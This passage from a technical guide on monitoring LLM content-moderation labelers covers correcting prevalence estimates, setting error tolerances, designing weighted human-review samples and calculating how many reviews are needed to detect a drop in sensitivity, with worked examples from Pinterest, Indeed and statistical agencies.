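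At Indeed, an LLM labeled about 4,000 records, and people reviewed about 100. Sensitivity was 73.5% and the false positive rate was 22.2%. Correcting for these errors raised the LLM's figure from 56.4% to 66.6%, because it had missed more positives than it had falsely flagged. The 95% confidence interval ran from 47.9% to 85.3%, which included the uncorrected figure. The company used the estimate to support going ahead, without treating it as precise. That seems reasonable for a choice between "high" and "low", but an interval this wide would be useless for tracking monthly changes.

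With too few reviews, the correction can produce impossible results. In the study of LLM recommenders, the false positive rate for one film dataset was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. This happens whenever the measured share is lower than the estimated false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that even a plausible corrected rate may be worse than the uncorrected one, because the added noise can outweigh the bias removed.

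Outdated error rates are a more serious danger for monitoring. Suppose the example labeler's sensitivity has fallen to 75%, but the team still corrects with 90%. Its corrected estimate is (4.70% − 1%) / 89%, or 4.16%, which is 0.84 points too low, compared with 0.30 points for the uncorrected figure. Fiedler found a similar failure when comparing two AI models on biology questions. One judge's J was 0.09 on answers from the first model and 0.38 on answers from the second. Using one set of error rates for both models made the better one look worse in this subject, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the truth.

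Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when prevalence changes, provided that r and f do not. An alternative method estimates the shares of marked and unmarked items that are truly positive, then applies those shares to the new labels. According to *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021), this method always has a smaller mean squared error if the reviewed items are a random sample of the population being measured. However, Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the shares come from a period with a different prevalence. The alternative is therefore better when there is a fresh validation sample, but Rogan–Gladen is better when error rates are reused from an earlier period, as long as the labeler has not changed.

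Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and monitors r and f against limits set for each policy. This keeps the metric simple and avoids adding noise to correct a small bias. A steady bias creates no false trend, although it misstates the level. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between LLM and human results approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. The example platform exceeds the first threshold from the start, since its false positive rate of 1% is 18% of the measured prevalence of 5.45%.

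### Setting the tolerance

The smallest change a metric is meant to detect limits how much labeling error the organisation can accept. If errors can move the metric as much as a real change would, nobody can tell the two apart. Pinterest calculates a minimum detectable change for each policy area, defined as the change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Policy area | LLM labels per day | Minimum detectable change in prevalence, relative to its average |
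|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

The figures are for typical configurations. Area C has the fewest labels but the smallest detectable change, because the areas differ in prevalence and in the quality of the model that guides the sampling. Another platform therefore cannot use the table to choose its own sample size.

The test compares two seven-day averages. If each day's estimate has a standard error σ and the days are independent, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/7). To be detected 80% of the time, a change must be about 2.8 times that standard error, or 1.5σ. This is roughly three-quarters of the half-width of a daily 95% confidence interval. Dobi and colleagues treat this as a best case, because real days are correlated, and check it against past data.

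These percentages describe changes in prevalence, not in labeler quality, so they do not mean that Pinterest can detect a 6% loss of sensitivity. The labels behind them come from an LLM, not human reviewers, and the calculation assumes that the labeler stays the same.

The figures can still give a tolerance for the labeler. Suppose the example platform wants to detect a 6% relative change in prevalence, from 5% to 4.7%. With r − f at 0.89, measured prevalence would fall by 0.89 × 0.30, or 0.27 points. A loss of sensitivity lowers measured prevalence by θ times the loss, so a fall in sensitivity of 5.3 points, from 90% to 84.7%, would look the same. An increase in the false positive rate raises measured prevalence by (1 − θ) times the increase, so a rise of 0.28 points, from 1% to 1.28%, would look like a 6% increase in violations.

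At a prevalence of 0.1% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit for sensitivity would still be about 5.4 points, but the false positive rate could rise by only 0.005 points. Checking for so small a rise with human reviews would be very expensive, so a platform measuring rare violations may have to accept a metric that detects only larger changes. The working tolerance should be tighter than these limits, because both error rates can shift in the same week and the reviews that measure them have sampling error.

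When labels trigger removals, the tolerated drop should depend on how much harm errors cause. On the example platform, a 5-point fall in sensitivity lets through 50 more violating posts a day, which may be acceptable for spam but not for threats of violence. The 15-point drop far exceeds even the limit for measurement, because it makes violations appear to fall by 17%.

### Failures that a pooled figure hides

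A labeler can stay within its overall tolerance and still fail badly for one group. Suppose 10% of the example platform's violating posts are in one language, and the labeler's sensitivity in that language falls from 90% to 45%. Overall sensitivity falls only 4.5 points, to 85.5% (0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 90%), which is within the 5.3-point limit. But speakers of that language now see 55 missed violations a day instead of 10.

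Differences between languages occur in practice. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) used three LLM judges to decide whether other models had complied with requests for misinformation. The judges agreed with people more than 85% of the time in most languages, but agreement was notably lower and more variable in Igbo, a Nigerian language. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) publishes results for individual languages so that an average cannot hide such gaps.

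The types of error can also differ between parts of a policy. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), every model was highly accurate on one set of chatbot conversations. When the researchers separated the results by moderation criterion, one criterion produced mainly false positives. On the others, most models tended either to miss unsafe content or to flag too much, depending on the dataset. A team could not tell from a single accuracy figure which instruction in the prompt to fix.

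Pinterest can use one daily sample to estimate prevalence by country, content age and where on the platform people saw the content. Error rates can be broken down the same way, but each group then has only a fraction of the human reviews, and checking many groups produces more false alarms. A platform therefore has to choose in advance the few languages and kinds of violation where a failure would do the most harm, and give each its own tolerance and enough reviews to check it.

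## Drawing the sample that people review

Human reviews give reliable error rates only if the team knows each item's chance of being selected for review and corrects for any differences. The chances don't have to be equal, and a design that favours some items can find more errors for the same effort.

### From selection to error rate

The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the population, meaning all the items that the result should describe, such as every post the labeler handled yesterday.
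2. Give each item an inclusion probability, which is a known chance, above zero, of entering the sample.
3. Let software draw the items at random with those chances. Nobody may swap a drawn item for an easier one.
4. Store each drawn item's inclusion probability, along with the versions of the model, prompt and policy behind its label.
5. Weight each review by 1 divided by the item's inclusion probability.

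The population should contain only items the labeler handles. In the 2021 Canadian census, software first coded the written answers that matched a list of expected responses, and machine-learning models then coded many of the rest. Stelmack (2021), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Coding of the 2021 Canadian Census Using fastText*, explains that testing the models on answers from the first step would have made them look too good, because those answers are easier.

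Weighting can't make up for items that had no chance of being selected. At Pinterest, new content may not have a risk score yet, so the system can give it the day's median score to keep it eligible.

A post with a 5% chance of selection stands for 20 posts like it, so its review gets a weight of 20. Suppose people review these six posts:

| Post | Inclusion probability | Weight | Was the label wrong? |
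|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2 | Yes |
| B | 50% | 2 | No |
| C | 50% | 2 | No |
| D | 25% | 4 | Yes |
| E | 10% | 10 | No |
| F | 5% | 20 | No |

Two of the six labels are wrong, or 33%. The weights add up to 40 and the wrong labels account for 6 of that, so the weighted error rate is 6 / 40, or 15%. The unweighted figure is too high because the design favoured posts that the labeler was likely to get wrong. The same calculation on only the truly violating posts gives the share that the labeler missed, and sensitivity is 100% minus that share. The calculation on only the truly permitted posts gives the false positive rate. For rates based on views, the team also multiplies each weight by the post's views.

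When some items have large weights, the result can depend heavily on a single label. If the label on F had been wrong instead of the label on D, the weighted error rate would have been 22 / 40, or 55%.

### Why targeted review gives the wrong rate

Many organisations already have people review appeals, flagged posts or low-confidence labels. These reviews cannot give the overall error rate, because items outside those groups have no chance of being selected. Appeals cover only the removals that somebody contested. A random sample of flagged posts gives an estimate of precision, but it contains none of the violations that the labeler missed.

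Low-confidence labels are wrong more often than others, but most errors can still be among high-confidence labels. Statistics Canada uses a machine-learning model to assign product codes to a retailer's sales records, and every four weeks people code 1,000 of the product descriptions as a check. Laroche and Tremblay report in *Assessing the Quality of a Coding Process* that the model was right for 87% of descriptions with a confidence score of at least 0.9, and for 63% of the others. Only about a tenth of descriptions scored below 0.9, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the errors had high confidence scores.

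Suppose the team on the example platform reviews the 1,000 least confident labels every day. The labeler misses 100 violating posts a day, and 60 of them are among those 1,000. Then sensitivity falls to 75%, and all 150 additional misses are labeled with high confidence. Because the team never reviews high-confidence labels, it still finds 60 misses a day, however long it continues, although the true number has risen from 100 to 250.

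Targeted review can also make a labeler look worse than it is. Statistics Canada considered judging its census models on answers that experts had already corrected. Stelmack notes that these answers were harder than average, partly because the first coders had referred the ones they could not code. The experts had also corrected many of them in bulk, accepting a few mistakes. The agency instead had experts recode a sample of answers one by one.

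A related mistake is to measure violations with the same scores that decide which posts to remove. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) call this "grading our own homework" in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* and warn that it underestimates prevalence, because the measurement leaves out the violations that the scores miss.

Targeted review is still a good way to correct individual labels, find unclear passages in a policy and collect difficult examples for the gold set. It can also help estimate the error rate if the team adds a random sample of everything else. On the example platform, the 1,000 least confident labels have an inclusion probability of 1, so each has a weight of 1. If the team also draws a random 200 of the other 19,000 posts, each of these has a weight of 95. After the drop, the random sample contains on average two of the 190 confident misses.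 Weighted, those two count as 190, and adding the other 60 misses gives the correct total of 250.

### Four ways to set the chances

| Design | Chance of selection | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The same for every post | Error rates per post |
| Stratified | Set separately for each group of posts | Enough reviews in every group |
| Exposure-weighted | Proportional to views | Error rates per view |
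| Risk-weighted | Higher for posts that another model scores as risky | Rare violations |

Uniform sampling is the simplest method and leaves the least room for mistakes, because every review has the same weight. But most reviews then go to ordinary permitted posts.

Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, or strata, and draws separately from each. The labeler's own labels are an obvious way to define the strata. Before the drop, the example labeler marks 1,090 posts a day and leaves 18,910 unmarked. If the team reviews 100 of each, the weights are 10.9 and 189.1. About 83 of the 100 marked posts are violations, so the sample measures precision well. It measures sensitivity badly because the 100 unmarked posts contain, on average, only about half a missed violation. With no misses in the sample, the estimated sensitivity is 100%. One miss lowers it to about 83%, and two lower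 it to about 70%.

Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026) tested stratification on relevance grades that three LLMs had given to three collections of search results, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*. They drew one grade at a time, looked up the human grade, and stopped when the margin of error fell to 0.05. Estimating the average size of the LLM's error took 12% to 76% fewer human grades when they stratified by the LLM's own grades than when they sampled uniformly. Adding the probability that the LLM had assigned to its grade raised the largest reduction to 86%.

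The results for kappa were worse. In one collection, the LLMs graded more than 85% of documents as irrelevant, which put nearly everything into one stratum. Estimating kappa for Mistral 7B then took 1,782 human grades with three strata, compared with 1,298 under uniform sampling. For Qwen3 30B, the average estimate was 0.13, while the true kappa was 0.21. Moderation labels are often even more lopsided, so a platform should not expect stratification to reduce the number of human grades needed to estimate kappa. Merlo and colleagues also warn that formulas meant for uniform samples can give biased estimates and invalid confidence intervals when applied to stratified ones.

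Exposure-weighted sampling suits a metric based on views. A post's chance of selection and its weight in the metric are both proportional to its views, so every review counts equally in the estimate. A uniform sample would consist mostly of posts that few people saw, and one popular post could dominate the estimate.

### Weighting by risk

Pinterest combines exposure and risk in one formula. For a post with C views and a risk score s from one of its safety models, the selection weight is

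w = C<sup>ν</sup>(s<sup>γ</sup> + ε).

A post's chance of being picked on any single draw is its selection weight w divided by the sum of all selection weights. The exponent ν controls how much views matter, and γ controls how much risk matters. The small constant ε keeps the chance above zero. Setting both exponents to 0 gives a uniform sample, while setting ν to 1 and γ to 0 gives a sample weighted by views. Pinterest sets both to 1.

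Raising γ sharply increases how much the sampling favors risky posts. Suppose two posts have the same number of views, but one has a risk score of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Ignoring ε, the riskier post is 9 times as likely to be drawn when γ is 1, 81 times when γ is 2, and 6,561 times when γ is 4. If the less risky post is drawn, its review gets that many times the weight of a review of the riskier post.

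Pinterest samples from tens of millions of items a day. For each item, its software generates a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U) / w, where w is the item's selection weight. It keeps the items with the smallest values. This takes a single pass through the data, and items with larger weights are more likely to be kept. An item's inclusion probability is approximately 1 − e<sup>−wτ</sup>, where τ is the largest value kept, so Pinterest stores τ with the sample.

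Uneven weights reduce the amount of information in a sample. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted reviews would be as informative. If a<sub>i</sub> is the final weight of review i, including views where the metric uses them, then

effective sample size = (Σa<sub>i</sub>)² / Σa<sub>i</sub>².

For the six posts above, this is 40² / 528, so the six reviews are worth about three.

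Dobi and colleagues tested different values of γ on an artificial population of 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% were violating. They drew 10,000 items at a time and repeated each test 500 times.

| γ | Width of the 95% interval, relative to no risk weighting | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 54% | 4,300 |
| 2 | about 46% | 800 |
| 4 | about 157% | about 100 |

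Moderate risk weighting (γ = 1) made the interval about 46% narrower. The extreme setting (γ = 4) made it 2.9 times as wide as the moderate one, and wider than ignoring risk did. Although 20% of the items drawn at that setting were violating, a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

The interval narrowed from γ = 0 to γ = 2 even though the effective sample size fell. This can happen because effective sample size depends only on the weights, not on what the reviews found. Moderate risk weighting gives the largest weights to low-risk items, almost all of which are permitted and add nothing to the count of violations. The sample also contains more violating items, with smaller weights, so the count varies less.

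A team therefore also has to watch the number of violating items in the sample. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average but the intervals widened by up to 63%. The effective sample size hardly changed, while the share of violating items in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. For a new policy, they recommend running γ = 0 and γ = 1 for a few days, then choosing the smallest γ that finds enough violating items while keeping the effective sample size above a set minimum.

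In production, weighting by risk as well as views multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Xu and colleagues also show how the sample's risk scores changed, using figures that Pinterest altered for confidentiality. With weighting by views alone, about 80% of the sample had scores in the lowest tenth of the range. With risk weighting added, every tenth contained at least 7% of the sample. The number of reviews this saves depends on the size of the drop that the team wants to detect, which the next section covers.

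The simulation measured prevalence and assumed that every label was correct. A team checking a labeler needs the risk score to find violations that the labeler misses. If the scoring model tends to miss the same violations, they rarely enter the sample, and each one that does has a very large weight. The estimate is still right on average, but it varies a lot from one sample to the next. Using a score from an unrelated model reduces this problem, as does a larger ε, which limits the differences in weight. With γ at 1 and ε at 0.1, a post with a score of 1 is at most 11 times as likely to be drawn as any other post with the same number of views.

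### Matching the validation sample to the measured sample

A metric based on views needs error rates weighted by views, which a convenient set of reviewed posts may not provide. Suppose 100 of the example platform's 19,000 permitted posts get half of all views of permitted posts. The labeler wrongly marks 5 of these 100 popular posts and 185 of the other 18,900. Its false positive rate is 1% by posts but about 3% by views. A uniform sample of 1,000 posts contains about five of the popular ones, too few to reveal their higher error rate.

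The mistake also distorts any correction of the total. If true prevalence is 5% of views, sensitivity is 90% and the false positive rate is 3%, measured prevalence is 7.35%. If the team corrects this using a false positive rate of 1%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 7.1% instead of 5%.

The simplest solution is to draw the validation sample at random from the measured sample. A post's chance of being reviewed is then its chance of entering the measured sample multiplied by the share of that sample that people review. If those are 10% and 5%, the post has a 0.5% chance of being reviewed, and its review has a weight of 200. The reviews represent the same population as the metric, and any link between errors and popularity or risk affects both in the same way.

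### Timing, copies and small groups

A team that can review 1,000 posts every four weeks can do so in one batch or at about 36 a day. If the batch is drawn from all four weeks, the two methods measure average quality equally well. A batch drawn from a single day measures only that day's quality. With batch review, a drop on the second day can also go unnoticed for almost four weeks. Daily reviews start to reflect a drop immediately, but 36 posts contain only about two violating ones, so the team has to combine several days before drawing conclusions. A batch is easier to organise when experts are available only occasionally. Daily reviews are the better choice for a labeler that a provider can change without notice.

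If 500 of the example platform's 20,000 posts are copies of one image, a uniform sample of 200 contains about five of them, and the team learns almost nothing more from reviewing all five than from reviewing one. The team can set the copies aside, review one, and compare the verdict with the labeler's label on all 500. This works as long as the policy treats the copies alike, so a copy with a caption that changes the image's meaning counts as a separate item. Statistics Canada similarly removes duplicate product descriptions before drawing its sample, and adds up the sales for each unique description so that common products still count for more.

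Small groups need their own quota. If one language accounts for 10% of posts, a uniform sample of 200 contains about 20 posts in that language, one of them violating. Reserving 100 of the 200 reviews for the language raises this to about five violating posts. The overall rate becomes less precise, because weighting posts in the language by 20 and all others by 180 reduces the effective sample size from 200 to 122. Even five violating posts are too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity, so the team would have to combine several weeks or add risk weighting within the language. Quotas have to be based on something known before the review, such as language or the age of the post.

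### Letting models pick the items

Researchers have also looked for samples that are more informative than random ones when expert labels are very expensive. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (NeurIPS 2025), Unell, Dullerud and colleagues compared seven ways to choose a small sample, including random selection, stratification, choosing items on which several models disagree, and drawing from clusters of similar items. They tested how well each method reproduced the intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency between a judge's scores and human ones. In the best case, precision improved by 41% over random selection. Their conference poster lists clustering as the best method, with a gain of up to 31% for small samples.

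A follow-up, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), draws 20 random subsets and measures the judge's agreement with other LLMs on each. Experts then label only the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset. In tests with 5 to 50 expert labels from sets of 300 items, the average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection. But the method beat random selection in only 54% of individual trials, and in about half of those with 50 labels.

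The method trades unbiased estimates for smaller errors on average. This can be a good trade for a one-off evaluation with 20 doctors' labels, but it is a poor one for monitoring because the selected items no longer have known inclusion probabilities and the method relies on other LLMs that may share the judge's mistakes.

### How statistical agencies do it

Statistical agencies have for years used machine learning to code survey answers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a model to convert employers' descriptions of workplace injuries into codes for details such as occupation, type of injury and cause. The model assigns a code when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and people code the rest, according to the bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. The model assigned 26% of occupation codes for 2014 and about 92% of all codes for 2021 and 2022. The share fell to 81%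 for 2023, after a change in the coding system. For 2020, people coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because the model had not been trained on such cases.

Sending low-confidence cases to people corrects many errors but leaves the high-confidence codes unchecked. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* therefore advises agencies to "hold back a sample of cases and continually reassess". The Bureau also had a panel of experts recode 1,000 sampled cases and used the results as a gold set to compare the model with human coders.

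Statistics Canada's retail check is one such continuing sample. The agency divides product descriptions into four strata by whether the product is new since the model was built and whether the confidence score is at least 0.9. Within each stratum, it sorts the descriptions by product code and sales and selects at regular intervals, so that the sample covers all kinds of products. Over eight samples, the model coded 84% of recurring products and 80% of new ones correctly. When Laroche and Tremblay also weighted the results by sales, the figures rose to 93% and 85%, and the gap widened from four percentage points to eight.

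The agency's Labour Force Survey shows how to divide human checking between a model's codes and those of human coders. Its staff used to code 15,000 to 20,000 records a month by hand. A model can now fully code about 3,000 of them, and both its codes and the human ones are randomly checked, at rates that depend on the previous month's errors. Evans and Oyarzun (2021), in *Need for Speed*, estimated the effect of checking half of the model's codes at first and 10% in the long run. The lower rate would let about 40 more of the model's errors through each month. But it would free people to check more of the harder records that human coders handle, which would let about 200 fewer errors through.

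## How many reviews it takes to detect a given drop

The number of reviews a team needs depends mainly on the size of the drop it wants to detect and on how rare violations are. It also depends on how good the labeler normally is and how often the team will accept a false alarm or a missed drop. One formula combines all of these factors. The case in which reviewers find no errors is simpler.

### When reviewers find no errors

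Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly drawn labels and all of them are correct. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

If reviewers find no errors in n reviews, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, or about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this approximation to surgeons who report no complications from an operation, for samples of more than 30 patients. If reviewers find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 reviews.

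The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) adjusts it for reviewers who miss some. The flaws in that study were problems, such as broken tools, in tests of AI agents. If 5% of transcripts have a flaw, a reviewer who notices 80% of flaws will find one in about 4% of transcripts. Ruling out a 5% rate therefore takes 3 / 0.04, or 75, transcripts in which the reviewer finds no flaws. A perfect reviewer would need about 60, and an automated scanner that notices half of the flaws would need about 120.

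The zero-error rule suits mistakes that should almost never happen. It does not work for the example labeler's ordinary errors, because the labeler is wrong on 1.45% of posts even when it works normally, and 300 reviews would find about four of them. The rule is also a weak test of sensitivity. If only 0.1% of posts were violating, 300 reviews of a labeler that marked nothing would find no errors 74% of the time.

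If reviewers check 300 posts that the labeler marked as permitted and find no violations, the violation rate among permitted posts could still be as high as 1%. The labeler marks 18,910 posts as permitted each day, so the platform could be missing up to 189 violations a day.

### The formula

To detect a drop, the team needs an alarm line, a result so low that a healthy labeler would rarely produce it. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the labeler's normal sensitivity, p<sub>1</sub> its sensitivity after the drop, and n the number of truly violating posts among the reviews. Even if nothing has changed, the sensitivity that the team observes varies from sample to sample, with a standard error of √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)/n). The team puts the alarm line z<sub>α</sub> standard errors below the normal level:

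alarm line = p<sub>0</sub> − z<sub>α</sub>√(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)/n).

A z<sub>α</sub> of 1.645 gives false alarms 5% of the time. After the drop, results vary around p<sub>1</sub> instead. For 80% of them to fall below the line, p<sub>1</sub> has to be 0.842 standard errors below it. This second multiplier is z<sub>β</sub>:

alarm line = p<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/n).

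Both expressions describe the same line, so the team can set them equal and solve for n:

n = [(z<sub>α</sub>√(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + z<sub>β</sub>√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))) / (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)]².

NIST, the US standards agency, gives the same formula in *Sample sizes required* for detecting a rise in defective products at a factory. The test is one-sided, so it detects only a change in the harmful direction.

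The two square roots measure how much the results vary by chance. They are largest when sensitivity is near 50%, so the same drop takes more reviews to detect in a mediocre labeler than in a good one. Detecting a fall from 70% to 55% takes 62 violating posts, nearly twice as many as a fall from 90% to 75%.

### The example platform

For the fall from 90% to 75%, the formula gives

n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.433) / 0.15]² = 32.7,

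or 33 violating posts after rounding up. Only one post in 20 is violating, so the team has to review about 660 uniformly sampled posts to find 33.

The formula approximates the number of misses with a smooth bell curve, which is only roughly accurate for 33 posts. Under the exact binomial distribution, if the team raises an alarm at 7 or more misses in 33, a healthy labeler triggers it 4% of the time, and a labeler with 75% sensitivity triggers it about 75% of the time, a little less than the intended 80%. Lowering the threshold to 6 misses would raise false alarms to 11%. To correct for the approximation, NIST's page recommends adding 1 / (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) to the sample size, which brings it to 40 violating posts, or 800 reviews. With an alarm at 8 or more misses, the false-alarm rate is still 4% and the detection power is 82%.

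The number of violating posts in a sample of 660 typically varies by five or six around the expected 33, so the team should set the threshold after counting the violations in the sample. If it finds 25, for example, the threshold should be 6 misses, and the chance of detecting the drop is only 62%.

Stricter requirements take more reviews, so allowing false alarms only 1% of the time and detecting the drop 90% of the time requires 70 violating posts, or 1,400 reviews. The false-alarm rate is for a single check, so a team that repeats the check every week will get more false alarms over a year. The formula also assumes that the reviewers are always right.

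The same fall in sensitivity lowers overall agreement from 98.55% to 97.80%. Detecting the drop in agreement takes about 1,820 reviews, nearly three times as many as detecting the drop in sensitivity, even though every review counts towards agreement and only one in 20 counts towards sensitivity. The 19,000 permitted posts add chance variation to the agreement rate but no information about missed violations.

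Detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 2% takes 793 permitted posts, or about 835 reviews in total. On the example platform, such a rise would mean 190 more wrongly marked posts a day.

**An uncertain baseline.** So far, the calculations have assumed that the team knows the normal sensitivity exactly. If it estimates the baseline from an earlier sample of the same size, both figures vary by chance. With p̄ as the average of p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub>, each sample then needs

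n = [(z<sub>α</sub>√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z<sub>β</sub>√(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) + p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))) / (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)]².

This gives 79 violating posts, or about 1,600 reviews, in each of the two periods. If the baseline sample is five times as large as the current one, the current period needs only about 860 reviews, so it is worth collecting plenty of reviews while the labeler is known to be working well.

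### Smaller drops and rarer violations

The table shows how many uniformly sampled posts the team has to review to detect a fall from 90% sensitivity, with 5% false alarms, 80% power and a known baseline.

| Prevalence | 5-point drop | 10-point drop | 15-point drop | 20-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,530 | 690 | 330 | 200 |
| 5% | 5,060 | 1,380 | 660 | 400 |
| 1% | 25,300 | 6,900 | 3,300 | 2,000 |
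| 0.5% | 50,600 | 13,800 | 6,600 | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 253,000 | 69,000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| Violating posts needed | 253 | 69 | 33 | 20 |

Down each column, the number of violating posts needed stays the same, but finding them takes more reviews as prevalence falls. At 0.5% prevalence, the original 660 reviews become 6,600. At 0.1%, the example platform would have only 20 violating posts a day, so detecting a 15-point drop would take two days' worth of posts even if people reviewed every one.

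Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of reviews needed, as each row of the table shows from right to left. Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many reviews. This is why the formula divides by the square of the drop. The factor in the table is about 3.5 to 3.7 rather than 4 because sensitivity varies slightly less by chance at 85% than at 80%, and at 80% than at 70%.

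Tight tolerances therefore require many reviews. The example platform's limit for prevalence measurement was a sensitivity loss of 5.3 points, which takes about 4,500 reviews to detect. The matching limit for the false positive rate was a rise from 1% to 1.28%, which takes about 9,000.

Comparing each week with the one before works badly for slow declines. When sensitivity falls by 1.5 points a week, as in the earlier example, detecting one week's fall would take about 105,000 reviews in each of the two weeks. But the drop from a fixed baseline, set before the decline began, reaches 15 points by the tenth week, and a few hundred reviews are enough to detect it.

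### Why the percentage reviewed matters little

The formula has no term for the number of posts on the platform. Detecting the 15-point drop takes about 660 reviews whether the platform has 20,000 posts a day (3.3% of them) or 2 million (0.033%). NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* uses the same binomial model for a continuous production process as for a sample from one large batch. The size of the population matters only when the sample is a large part of it. For the platform with 20,000 posts, correcting for population size reduces the requirement only to about 640.

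*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) illustrates this with sentences that an LLM had sorted by how they used the verb "consider". The paper recommends estimating accuracy to within one percentage point, which it says usually means checking 1–3% of a dataset of 50,000 to 150,000 sentences. At 96% accuracy, its method requires checking about 1,430 sentences (2.9%) in the smallest of these datasets and 1,460 (1.0%) in the largest, so tripling the dataset adds about 2% to the work.

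The number of items in the class the team cares about is what matters. For this reason, *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers revisions to labeling instructions, plans its test samples by the number of documents in the affected class. Mohl and colleagues likewise aimed for 100 confirmed flaws to estimate what share of flaws their scanners caught. They expected a margin of 8.5 percentage points either way if the true sensitivity was 85%. If 10% of transcripts contain a flaw, people have to read about 1,000 to find 100.

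They fell short of that target even after choosing many transcripts that the scanners had flagged. People reviewed 167 transcripts for broken tools and confirmed 10 flaws. The GPT-5.4 scanner's estimated sensitivity was 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 100%. Reporting only the 167 reviews would make this estimate look far more precise than it is.

### What a risk score saves

The team can do better than a uniform sample by looking where the errors are likely to be.

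All missed violations are among the posts that the labeler left unmarked, where they rise from 100 in 18,910 posts (0.53%) before the drop to 250 in 19,060 (1.31%) after it. Detecting this increase takes about 755 reviews of unmarked posts, slightly more than the 660 needed with a sample of all posts. A sample of all posts also includes violations that the labeler caught, which allows a more precise comparison.

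Ranking the unmarked posts by risk reduces the number of reviews needed. Suppose another model scores the posts, and the top-scored tenth holds 80% of the misses both before and after the drop. In that tenth, missed violations rise from 80 in 1,891 posts (4.2%) to 200 in 1,906 (10.5%). About 89 reviews are enough to detect this increase.

The drawback is that nobody reviews the other nine-tenths of the unmarked posts. If all 150 new misses fell among them, the team would see no change, as can also happen when it reviews only low-confidence labels.

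A better design reviews some of both groups. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, give the split that makes the estimate most precise. Each group's share of the reviews should be proportional to

N<sub>h</sub>√(p<sub>h</sub>(1 − p<sub>h</sub>)),

where N<sub>h</sub> is the number of posts in the group and p<sub>h</sub> the share of them that are missed violations. In the example, the top tenth should get about 39% of the reviews. The team then needs about 370 in total, half of the original 755, and has an estimate that covers all unmarked posts. If all the new misses were in the lower nine-tenths, this design would still raise an alarm roughly 70% of the time. These figures are approximate because the lower group contains so few misses.

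Because p<sub>h</sub> is unknown in advance, Wei and colleagues estimate it from a small pilot sample in each group. They tried this on six Reddit forums, looking for personal attacks that moderators had left up. They divided comments into eight groups by risk score and reviewed 50 from each. This design needed 15% to 42% fewer reviews than uniform sampling to reach the same precision, even though they had trained the scoring model on comments from a different forum.

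Those savings are more realistic than the fall from 755 to 89, which depends on a very good risk score and gives up most of the coverage. Precise estimates of rare errors also still require many reviews. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a 1% share of missed violations to within a fifth of its value takes 9,508 uniformly sampled reviews, and a 0.1% share takes 95,941.

False positives are easier to target, because they are all among the marked posts. If the false positive rate doubles from 1% to 2%, precision falls from 83% to 70%. Detecting the change takes 68 reviews if reviewers sample only marked posts, compared with 835 if they sample from all posts.

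However, changes in prevalence can trigger both of these targeted checks. If violations halved while the labeler stayed the same, precision would also fall to 70%. If violations rose to 12.5% of posts, a healthy labeler would miss 250 a day. The number of marked posts helps to tell these cases apart:

| What happened | What reviewers see | Posts marked per day (normally 1,090) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate doubled | Precision falls to 70% | 1,280 |
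| Violations halved | Precision falls to 70% | 645 |
| Sensitivity fell to 75% | 250 missed violations | 940 |
| Violations rose to 12.5% | 250 missed violations | 2,425 |

### Groups of similar posts

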